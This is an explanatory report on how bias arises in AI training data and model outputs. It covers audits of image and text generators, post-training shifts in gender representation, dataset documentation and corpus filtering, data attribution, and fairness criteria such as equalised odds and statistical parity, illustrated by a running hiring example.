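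Kirk and colleagues suggested that people write more about exceptions, such as male nurses, which could explain the pull towards parity, but they did not measure the training data. Later work on other models found exaggeration instead. Kotek and Dockum (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four models and found that the models' choices of occupation were closer to popular perceptions of men's and women's jobs than to official statistics, and more extreme than either.

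Image generators' output is often much further from any real population. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, first posted in February 2026, Wei, Gulati and colleagues audited eight models released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They generated 1,000 faces per model with a prompt for a photorealistic portrait of a person, then used software to classify each face by sex, race and age. They compared the results with United Nations estimates of the world's population. There are no direct world figures for race, so they approximated them from each country's population.

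The clearest distortion was in age. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. In three models, at least 80% of the faces were White, compared with about 11% in the reference. The models differed most on gender. Four produced mainly men, two produced mainly women, and two came close to an even split.

Checking each characteristic separately can miss groups that are rare only in combination. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 17.2% of its faces female and 13.9% Black, and nearly all of them were under 40. If these traits were independent, about 2.3% of the faces would have shown young Black women, but only 0.6% did. The average across all eight models was 1.3%, compared with a world benchmark of 5.3%. Young Black women's true share of the world population is probably higher than that, because the benchmark also assumes independence and sub-Saharan Africa has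 an unusually young population.

Wei and colleagues then compared each group of models with the population it was mainly meant to serve. The Western models over-represented White people less when measured against the United States and Europe. Hunyuan, a Chinese model, made about 90% of its faces Asian, which is close to China's share but far from the world's. Most of the other Chinese models fell well short of China's share. The models over-represented young adults whichever population was used for comparison, so this finding depends least on the researchers' choices.

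Small changes to the prompt also altered who appeared. Kolors, another Chinese model, produced 46.2% women with the English prompt and 0.3% with a gender-neutral Chinese one. Asking for a "disgusted" person raised the average share of White faces across the eight models from 49% to 81%. A bias figure measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for others.

A later audit used prompts for which the expected racial composition varies. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, published in November 2026, asked three models for people with a certain occupation, home town or surname. Their proxies differ from the proxy labels of the previous section. They are details that don't mention race but correlate with it, and the US census records the racial composition of each. The researchers generated 100 images for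 each of 150 prompts and measured the distance from the census figures as

TVD = ½ × (|M₁ − W₁| + |M₂ − W₂| + …)

where each pair gives one racial group's share of the images and of the real population. This quantity, the total variation distance, is the smallest share of the images that would have to change group to match the census. It averaged 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

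All three models under-represented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%, and it fell furthest short for places and surnames where their share was above 40%. For example, "A person from Baltimore" produced far too many White people. The models were fairly accurate for software developers, few of whom are Black or Hispanic in reality. Mucher and colleagues say they don't regard demographic accuracy as the preferred benchmark, because accurate images can reinforce past exclusion.

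The ranking of the three models also depends on which population they are compared with. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the American census partly because it generated many Asian people, and the researchers note that this mix is closer to the world's population. Classifying faces also adds uncertainty. Two members of the team agreed only moderately about who looked Hispanic, and the AI classifier they used applied that label more often than they did. The shortfall of Black people is more reliable than any figure for Hispanic people.

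Neither audit examined training data, so neither can show whether the models copied a skew in the data or added to it. Wei and colleagues cite research by Girrbach and others in which patterns in the training data predicted a substantial part of the bias in image generators, which suggests that the models copied much of that bias.

### When later training goes past both data and reality

Recent language models often differ from reality in the opposite direction from the stereotype. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models. Women hold about 33% of American chief executive jobs, but they made up 77% to 100% of the American chief executives generated, depending on the model.

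In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that all ten models they tested generated fewer men, on average, than labour statistics or people's stereotypes would imply. They asked the models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only five.

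Yet the order of the occupations stayed conventional. Chen and colleagues ranked them by the share of men in the stories and compared this ranking with one from labour statistics and one from ratings of how masculine people think each job is. For every model, the stories matched the ratings better than the statistics, though often by a small margin. GPT-4o scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the statistics, where 1 means an identical order. The ratings date from 2003, so they may not describe current stereotypes well.

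A model can generate more female characters and keep the same stereotypes if something raises the share of women in every occupation. The simplest such change multiplies the odds of a female character, p/(1 − p), by a constant. With a multiplier of about 3, a job that was 2% female becomes 6% female, one that was 25% becomes about 50%, and one that was 90% becomes 96%. The occupations keep the same order when ranked by their share of women.

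Chen and colleagues suspected that the shift came from post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They thought developers trying to correct for historical imbalances may have overcorrected. Their evidence was that GPT-2 XL, which came out before post-training was common, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o also differ in size, age and pretraining data, any of which could have changed the result.

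Gadhia and colleagues compared the training stages of OLMo 3, a language model whose developers released its training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked each copy of the 7-billion-parameter version to write about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Occupation still had a far larger effect than training stage. The odds that a carpenter was a woman were less than a hundredth of the odds for an artist, while the odds for a secretary were about eight times those for an artist.

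These results support only part of Chen and colleagues' explanation. The pretrained version of OLMo 3 already overrepresented women relative to the American workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues initially considered. Later training widened this gap.

The size of the first step is also somewhat uncertain. The pretrained model couldn't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the start of a first-person description to continue, whereas they asked the later copies to write a narrative. The jump to 2.31 therefore combines a change in training with a change in prompt, the kind of mismatch that inflated the early estimates for Stable Diffusion. The three later copies received the same prompt, but the differences between them are small relative to the margins of error.

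Copying does not explain the shift either. In the fine-tuning data's approximately 2.1 million examples, female words are only 7.7% more common than male ones, and the examples that mention the 15 occupations mostly associate them with men. If the fine-tuned model had copied those associations, it should have generated fewer women in these jobs.

The number of women a model generates doesn't show how it describes them. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men considerably more varied. It had a smaller effect on stories about women after fine-tuning and no clear effect after the later stages. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally raised scores for expertise but left the order of demographic groups much the same.

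The OLMo 3 experiments cover only one small model, and they show where the shift occurs but not what causes it. To find the cause, researchers would have to retrain the model several times, changing one part of the post-training data each time, and give every version the same prompt.

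## How can an auditor trace a bias to the way the data were produced?

When a model treats groups differently, the cause often lies in decisions that people made long before training. An auditor looks for it by reconstructing the data-generating process, the chain of events, decisions, measurements and selections by which something in the world becomes a record in a dataset. No single test covers the whole chain, so a thorough audit has several steps:

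- write down who recorded what, why, and under which incentives;
- compare the composition of the data with a reference population;
- compare the labels with a better measurement on a subsample;
- check error rates and missing values by group;
- examine what filters removed;
- trace the model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

### How people made the records

In the hiring example, the auditor would ask which managers made the decisions, what information they had, whether anyone reviewed their choices, and what the employer rewarded them for. Managers under pressure to fill posts quickly might have favoured applicants who resembled earlier hires. The answers can reveal a proxy label or a selective labels problem before the auditor calculates anything. But they can't show how large the bias is, and managers may be unaware of their own prejudice or unwilling to admit it.

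Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the creators of every dataset publish such a history with it. They named the idea after the sheets supplied with electronic components. Their questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. An auditor tracing bias can directly use the answers to several of them, including whether the data are a sample and how anyone checked that it is representative, what information is missing and why, which subpopulations the dataset identifies, and who collected the data and for what pay. Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped the questions would make creators reconsider their choices while they could still change them. They also warned that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so an auditor still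 has to check the data.

Many datasets come without an explanation of how they were made. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four online repositories, using a checklist based largely on datasheets. Very few had documentation that covered more than half of the checklist. Most pages described the examples and their past uses, but far fewer explained how the dataset was made.

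| Information | Share of datasets that gave it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the dataset for | 95% |
| Description of the examples | 92% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| Missing values | 50% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected the data | 19% |
| Who collected the data, and for what pay | 8% |

The study first appeared in 2023 and covered only the datasets' download pages, so accompanying papers may fill some gaps. The repository's own form seems to make a large difference to what is documented. All 25 datasets on OpenML had information about missing values, while none of the 25 on Hugging Face did. Popular datasets are also documented more often. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,433 dataset cards, Hugging Face's version of a datasheet. The analysis found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded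 datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

### Checking the records against something better

Comparing the data with a reference population can reveal that some people are missing. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) gives the example of StreetBump, a 2012 app that used the motion sensors in Boston residents' phones to detect potholes. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the app recorded too few of the potholes there. An auditor could have found the problem by comparing where the users lived with census data. But a dataset can match its reference population exactly and still have biased labels. The hiring files, for example, contain all 100 applicants from each group, but 20 of the labels are wrong.

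To find wrong labels, the auditor needs a better measurement for at least some of the cases. The employer could give a work test to a random sample of rejected applicants and have assessors mark it without knowing anyone's group. None of the 50 rejected applicants in group A would turn out to be qualified, but 20 of the 70 in group B would, so a random sample of 35 from group B should include about ten qualified people. The sample has to include rejected applicants because everyone the managers hired was qualified, so testing only those hired would reveal no wrong labels.

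Comparing the labels with a new measurement is the most direct test for label bias, but it is only as reliable as that measurement. A work test that favoured group A could repeat the managers' mistake. In criminal justice, the comparison is difficult because nobody has a reliable record of who reoffended. The test also can't rule out historical bias, which even perfect labels can carry.

Checking a model's error rates by group is easier. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Poland, 2022) lists free software for this, such as Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which offers more than 70 measures of fairness. A higher error rate in one group may mean that the data contain too few examples of it, or that the features are less informative about its members. But these comparisons normally use the recorded labels, so they can't detect the managers' bias unless the auditor uses the reassessed labels.

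Missing values can also differ between groups. Suppose 5 of the 100 files from A and 30 of the 100 from B lack an exam result, and the developer deletes incomplete files. Group B then falls from 50% of the data to 42%, and its remaining members may not be typical. Filling the gaps with the most common result would keep everyone in the data but hide the difference in missing values. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that a datasheet record how the creators dealt with missing values and why. The count doesn't explain why the results are missing, so the auditor has to ask the people who kept the records.

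### What the filters removed

Developers who train language models on web text first discard pages they consider unsuitable. An auditor who sees only the finished dataset can't tell what they discarded. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared filtered and unfiltered versions of C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages used to train early language models such as T5. C4's creators started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One of their filters dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist, which originated in a search engine's autocomplete feature.

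The blocklist was meant to remove offensive and sexual content, but in a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual material. Other clusters concerned medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues used software that guesses a text's dialect and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

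Newer corpora have similar problems. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many but not all African Americans use. In every corpus except one restricted to educational pages, it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. The researchers also tested 16 automated filters, which judge a text's language, toxicity or quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

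Filters explain only part of the shortage, however. African American Language made up 0.07% of C4 with the blocklist and 0.11% without it, so it was already very rare before the blocklist was applied. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, partly because everyday speech is seldom written down online.

Even these small shares are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts that the dialect software had picked out. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts that the software had labelled with 50–60% confidence, but in only 23.0% of those it had labelled with at least 90% confidence. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne's. Dodge and colleagues used the same software, so their figure of 42% describes pages that the software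 labelled as African American English, many of which probably weren't.

Local knowledge is hard to replace in this work. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of Slovak web text that AI agents can repeat, but people who know Slovak must supply the checks.

Filters also differ in whom they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the lost mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A filter that kept only text resembling a "high-quality" collection removed more mentions of men than of women, with a much wider gap (44.6% for Western men and 33.1% for Western women). Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but their figures support this mainly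 for filters aimed at harmful content. The study also doesn't cover text about people who aren't in Wikidata.

### When nobody recorded the group

Most of these checks require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, and many datasets lack that information. Dodge and colleagues classified dialects because they considered working out the identity of each page's author infeasible and ethically questionable.

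Xiang notes that people who are asked directly may fear that someone will use their answers to discriminate against them, and data protection law may restrict what an auditor can record. In 2018, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of labelled photographs from the website Flickr that researchers could use to test their models for bias. IBM faced a lawsuit for processing people's biometric information without proper consent, as did Microsoft and Google for using the dataset. IBM withdrew the dataset. According to Xiang, other image datasets drawn from Flickr remained available and had not led to lawsuits.

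Auditors therefore often infer group membership, and their mistakes can hide a bias. Suppose that managers hired 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and that software puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, whether or not the managers hired them. The apparent hiring rates are then

A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

and a gap of 20 percentage points looks like 12. If the mistakes are related to who got hired, the gap may look smaller or larger than it is.

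Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had to use software to infer which groups about 200 million figures belonged to in LAION-400M, one of the LAION image collections. The software labelled 42% of the figures as men and 35% as women. People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in images with crime-related captions as in images overall, and people who looked Black were about one and a half times as common.

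Two people checked 648 of the images and often disagreed about race. Their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The software agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.64), which suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from the categories themselves. These combine race with ethnicity and region, and they record how someone looks to others, which may not match how that person identifies. The choice of categories also affects the findings. The strongest association in the results would have disappeared if the researchers had merged Middle Eastern people with the far larger White group, which appeared with crime words less often than expected.

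It is also hard to establish where a text comes from. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were on servers in the United States and that Indian servers held only 3.4% as many pages as US servers, but a website's server may be far from its authors. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign regions to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web text, but succeeded for only 25.6% of the 30.9 billion documents.

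They then compared a sample of their labels with each server's location and with the region stated in the page's code. Even for the labels they were most confident in, all three sources agreed in just 9.1% of cases and all three differed in 14.4%. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of the sources is wrong, because a page may have no single correct country. For example, an Egyptian recipe in Arabic may be hosted on a French server under a .com address.

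### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. In the simplest version of the hiring example, the model gives the 50 qualified people in B a score of 30/50, or 0.600. Without one of the 20 rejections, the score would be 30/49, or 0.612. Without one of the 30 hires, it would be 29/49, or 0.592. Each rejection therefore lowers the score by about 0.012, and each hire raises it by about 0.008.

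Removing every example in turn and retraining would take far too long for a large model. Influence functions approximate the answer from a model that has already finished training. They estimate how the error on a test case k would change if a training example j counted slightly more:

influence of j on k ≈ −(gradient for k) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for j)

A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the error on an example responds to small changes in the model's internal settings. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current settings, which determines how far those settings would move if j were given more weight. A positive influence means that the extra weight would make the model worse at k.

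In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used this method to search for wrong labels. They took images of handwritten 4s and 9s and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, to imitate annotators who misjudge one group. Then they averaged each training image's influence on the test images that the model got wrong. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. In a second test, on chest X-rays, they changed 20% of the positive diagnoses of one lung condition to negative, and the false labels again tended to have higher influence scores.

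The researchers had planted these errors at random, and they had test images with trustworthy labels. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) took a similar approach to social bias. It planted 150 gender-biased biographies among 10,000 others, used attribution to look for them, and retrained the model without the flagged examples. An employer's problem is harder, because the managers' errors may follow a pattern and the test cases contain the same errors. An auditor could use attribution to show that 20 rejections lower the scores of qualified people in B, but would still need the work test to show that the rejections were mistakes.

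Attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Retraining the model without the suspect examples is a stronger test, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, such checks took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

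Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, traced social bias to word associations and whole sources of text instead of single documents. They gave language models pairs of sentences, such as one that calls people in Italy lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded how often each model found the stereotype more probable. Then they measured how strongly the words in each pair were associated in the training text, using

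PMI(u, v) = log [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

which is positive when the words u and v appear together more often than chance would predict. The stronger a stereotyped association was in the text, the more strongly the models tended to prefer the stereotype. This correlation appeared early in pretraining and lasted through the later stages. The researchers think that models acquire stereotypes in the same way as they learn which words generally go together.

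Such a correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the preference, so Yahia and colleagues also compared models trained on different mixtures of data. Leaving out text from Reddit, an online forum, brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but moved race scores up on one and down on the other. Chance may explain some of these differences. Ten smaller models trained on the same data with different random seeds varied by 19.4 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance, but by only 3.9 points overall. An auditor who compared one model trained with Reddit text and one trained without it could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the data.

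Girrbach and colleagues found a similar correlation for images. For 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the matching training images with how strongly a model linked the category to women. A straight line explained 57–71% of the variation between categories in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. They describe this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias, but that is not the share of the bias that comes from the data. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, a straight line would explain 100% of the variation, even though half of each imbalance in the model would be amplification.

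### What an outsider can do

C4, LAION-400M and FineWeb are public, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them. Auditors can't examine the training data of most models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in their metadata. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they included open corpora built to replicate commercial ones. An audit of a substitute can suggest a cause but can't confirm that the hidden data have the same fault.

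Filters are often secret too. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality text but gives few details.

An outsider without access to the data can still read any available documentation and test the model's outputs, for instance by comparing them with population statistics. Such tests can show that the outputs are skewed, but usually not why. Regulators can sometimes learn more. For example, the Massachusetts allegations against Earnest included details of its models and underwriting that would be hard to discover from loan decisions alone.

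Poland suggests that companies could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could then publish an audit's result while keeping its data and model secret. Outsiders would still need to know which test the company had run, because a biased model can pass a test that scores it against biased labels.

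## Can the data alone show which correction is right?

An employer who suspects that its hiring files are biased can't tell from the files alone how far to correct them. If the files show 50 hires from 100 applicants in group A and 30 from 100 in group B, two very different histories could have produced those numbers.

| | Biased managers | Fair managers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants in A | 50 | 50 |
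| Qualified applicants in B | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants in B whom the managers rejected | 20 | 0 |
| Hires in the files | 50 and 30 | 50 and 30 |
| Hires that a perfectly accurate model would recommend | 50 and 50 | 50 and 30 |

Many other histories fit too. Let q be the number of qualified applicants in B and ν the share of them whom the managers wrongly rejected. If the managers hired nobody who was unqualified, the files fix only the product:

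q × (1 − ν) = 30

Thirty people would be hired if 50 applicants were qualified and 40% of them were rejected, if 40 were qualified and 25% were rejected, or if 30 were qualified and none were rejected. If the managers did hire some unqualified people, A might also have had only 30 qualified applicants, with the other 20 hired out of favouritism. The right correction would then be to hire fewer people from A. More files of the same kind wouldn't separate how many applicants were qualified (q) from how often qualified applicants were rejected (ν).

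### Construct, observed and decision spaces

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision using three spaces. Construct space contains the qualities that the decision should depend on, observed space contains the recorded stand-ins for them, and decision space contains the outcomes. For example, a college may want students with grit, but it admits or rejects applicants using only their scores from a self-rated survey. Each space has a measure of distance, meaning how alike two people are for the purpose at hand. Because an algorithm works only from observed space, any claim that its decisions are fair rests on an assumption about construct space.

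Friedler and colleagues formalise two such assumptions, or worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records preserve the real differences between people. There is a mapping f from construct space to observed space such that, for any two people p and q,

|d(p, q) − d̂(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ε

where d and d̂ are the distances in the two spaces and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Under "we're all equal", the groups are almost identical in construct space. For every pair of groups Xᵢ and Xⱼ,

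W(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) < ε

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance by which we would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's.

One of these worldviews concerns the records and the other concerns the people, so both can be true, if the groups are equal and the records are accurate, or both false, if the groups differ somewhat and the records exaggerate the difference. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American test-takers. That is evidence against "what you see is what you get", but it doesn't establish that the groups are equal.

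Each worldview supports a different kind of rule. If the records are accurate, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly, though any yes-or-no decision will separate some people who are nearly identical. That rule passes on any distortion in the records. If the groups are equal, the college can avoid discrimination by making similar decisions about each group overall, but this penalises members of the stronger group when the groups really differ.

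The answer also depends on which construct the college chooses. Groups may differ in achievement at 18 because of their schooling, yet be equal in potential at birth. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but the college treats them as equal because the causes were outside the applicants' control. This is a moral position, which no data could refute. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi later developed it.

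### Which fairness test suits which worldview?

Yeom and Tschantz simplify the worldviews so that they can compare tests of fairness. Let Y′ be the construct and let Y now be the recorded label, which may be wrong. "What you see is what you get" becomes Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is statistically independent of group. They define disparity amplification as a gap between groups in a model's predictions that is larger than the gap in the construct:

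|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | G = A) − P(Y′ = 1 | G = B)|

A model that recommends 50 people from A and 30 from B has a gap of 20 percentage points. If the managers were biased, the real gap is zero and the model amplifies it, but if they were fair, the real gap is also 20 points and the model doesn't amplify it.

Yeom and Tschantz say a test suits a worldview if a perfectly accurate model would pass it and passing it rules out amplification. By this standard, statistical parity suits "we're all equal", and equalised odds suits "what you see is what you get". Equalised odds is a stricter version of equal opportunity that also requires the model to accept unqualified people at the same rate in each group.

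The two tests fail in different ways when the worldview is wrong. Statistical parity always prevents amplification, since it allows no gap at all, but if the groups really differ it limits accuracy (averaged over the two groups) to

1 − ½ × real gap

If 50 people in A and 30 in B are qualified, the limit is 90%. For instance, the employer could hire 40 from each group, rejecting ten qualified people in A and hiring ten unqualified people in B. By contrast, a model that copies biased managers satisfies equalised odds, as it does equal opportunity, when the managers' decisions serve as the labels.

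A third test, predictive parity, requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for both groups. Yeom and Tschantz prove that this test doesn't limit the gap under either worldview. A model can pass even if it gives nearly everyone in one group the favourable prediction and nearly everyone in the other the unfavourable one.

They think that neither extreme is likely to be true in practice, so they add a range of worldviews between them:

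real gap = α × recorded gap

where α lies between 0 and 1. The matching test allows the model a gap of at most α times the recorded one. An employer who believes that half of the 20-point gap is real would set α at 0.5, and could accept a model that recommends 50 people from A and 40 from B. If that belief is right, insisting on no gap at all would cap accuracy at 95%, while allowing the full 20 points would permit amplification. Yeom and Tschantz leave the value of α to social research and public dialogue. Their range also leaves out the possibility that the records understate a real gap.

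Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, show how someone might choose in practice. They consider systems that predict which university students will struggle, so that staff can help them. They accept that grading is biased, but still choose "what you see is what you get" and equalised odds, because a student's final average follows from earlier grades, whether or not those were fair. This argument works if the construct is the final average, but fails if it is what students have learned, because biased grades don't measure that accurately. Their stronger argument is that a correct prediction is the favourable outcome for every student, since those who are struggling get help and the others don't need it.

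### Recovering the best model from biased records

If the groups really are equally qualified, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves this for a simplified setting, which a variation on the hiring example can illustrate.

Suppose that half the applicants in each group have strong CVs, and that 80% of them are qualified, compared with 20% of those with weak CVs. The best rule is to hire everyone with a strong CV, which is wrong for 20% of people in each group. Blum and Stangl call this error rate η. They allow the best rule to differ between groups, but it must accept the same share of each group and make errors at random, at the same rate in both.

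Bias then affects only group B's records, in one or both of two ways. With under-representation bias, each qualified person stays in the data with probability β₊ and each unqualified person with probability β₋. With labelling bias, each remaining qualified person is recorded as unqualified with probability ν.

This example has 100 applicants from each group, with nobody missing and ν at 0.5. In B, 40 of the 50 people with strong CVs are qualified, but only 20 of them have a favourable label. A model trained for accuracy alone will therefore reject everyone in B.

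| Rule | Mistakes according to the records | Real mistakes | Share of favourable labels accepted in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire strong CVs from A, nobody from B | 45 | 70 | 80% and 0% |
| Hire strong CVs from both | 55 | 40 | 80% and 80% |
| Hire nobody | 75 | 100 | 0% and 0% |

An equal-opportunity constraint excludes the rule that hires nobody from B. Under the constraint, the model could reject all of B only if it also rejected all of A, which would produce many mistakes on A's accurate records. The constraint allows the best rule because the mislabelling affected the same fraction of qualified people with strong and weak CVs, so 80% of B's favourable labels still belong to people with strong CVs. Of the rules that satisfy the constraint, the one with the fewest recorded mistakes also has the fewest real mistakes.

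Let r be group B's share of the population. Blum and Stangl prove that training with the constraint finds the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality ensures that the best rule beats hiring nobody, and the second that it beats hiring everybody. In both, the term with (1 − r) represents the influence of A's accurate records. In the example, the first inequality fails once B makes up three-quarters of applicants, and beyond that point training rejects everyone in both groups. If B is no more than a third of the population and η is below 25%, both inequalities hold for any bias that leaves some correctly labelled people from B in the data.

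In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) strengthen the result by proving that recovery is impossible in this simplified world when either condition fails. They also extend it to error rates that vary by a limited amount between people, and to more realistic data if the model can decline to judge uncertain cases. But they find that recovery can eventually become impossible if the same bias distorts the data repeatedly.

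The inequalities rest on demanding assumptions: group A's records are accurate, the groups are equally qualified, and qualified members of B are mislabelled at random. In an earlier version of the hiring example, the managers rejected everyone with an evening degree, all of whom were qualified members of B. A model that copies those managers accepts everyone labelled favourably in both groups. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity as measured from the files, so the constraint does not correct it.

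### Different biases need different remedies

Mislabelled people and missing people can both lower B's recorded hiring rate, but they change the data in different ways. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out the difference. Let P be the true probability that someone with a given CV is qualified, and P_D the probability in the data. If managers mislabel qualified people at random, then

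P_D = (1 − ν) × P

Selection bias multiplies the odds instead:

P_D / (1 − P_D) = δ × P / (1 − P)

where δ is the chance that a qualified person enters the data divided by the chance that an unqualified person does.

Mislabelling doesn't change anyone's CV, so the best rule, hiring everyone with a strong CV, still selects 50% of each group and satisfies statistical parity. If instead every label is right but half of B's qualified applicants are missing, the files contain 75 people from B, of whom 30, or 40%, have strong CVs. The best rule then selects 50% of A and 40% of B. Forcing the two rates to match makes the model worse, because it has to hire people from B with weak CVs or reject people from A with strong ones.

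Favier and colleagues use this result to explain experiments by Wick and others, in which training models for parity corrected label bias but overcorrected when the data had selection bias. One model avoided this because the researchers measured its parity on a separate, unbiased sample of people. That sample didn't need labels, so an employer might be able to build a similar one from a representative set of CVs.

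The table shows which remedies can recover the best rule in Blum and Stangl's simplified world, provided the bias isn't too severe.

| Remedy | Missing people | Mislabelled people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Statistical parity | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalised odds fails under mislabelling because accepting a qualified person with the wrong label counts as a mistake. In the CV example, the best rule accepts 20% of people with unfavourable labels in A but 40% in B. Blum and Stangl say statistical parity also fails under mislabelling, but this seems to be an error, since the best rule still selects half of each group. When nobody is missing from the data, Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for parity are the same as those for equal opportunity.

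Reweighting makes some examples count more than others, in this case until B has the same proportion of favourable labels as A. It can fail when two biases offset each other. Suppose A's proportion is 25%, and B has 300 unqualified and 100 qualified applicants. If 200 of B's unqualified applicants are missing from the files and managers mislabel 50 of the qualified ones, 50 of B's 200 records have favourable labels. That is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. The evidence for reweighting is mixed even when there is only one bias. Favier and colleagues report that it failed against label bias in Wick's experiments. In their own experiments, its results were disappointing even against selection bias, which they couldn't fully explain.

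The data can sometimes rule out an account of how it became biased, if we assume that the bias occurs at random within each group. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset in which 71% of men and 27% of women have favourable labels. Every man with a doctorate has a favourable label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has an unfavourable one, so random mislabelling can't have affected the men. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have favourable labels, so mislabelling can't have turned more than a third of women's favourable labels into unfavourable ones. The true rate for women is therefore at most 41%, so it can't have equalled the men's 71%.

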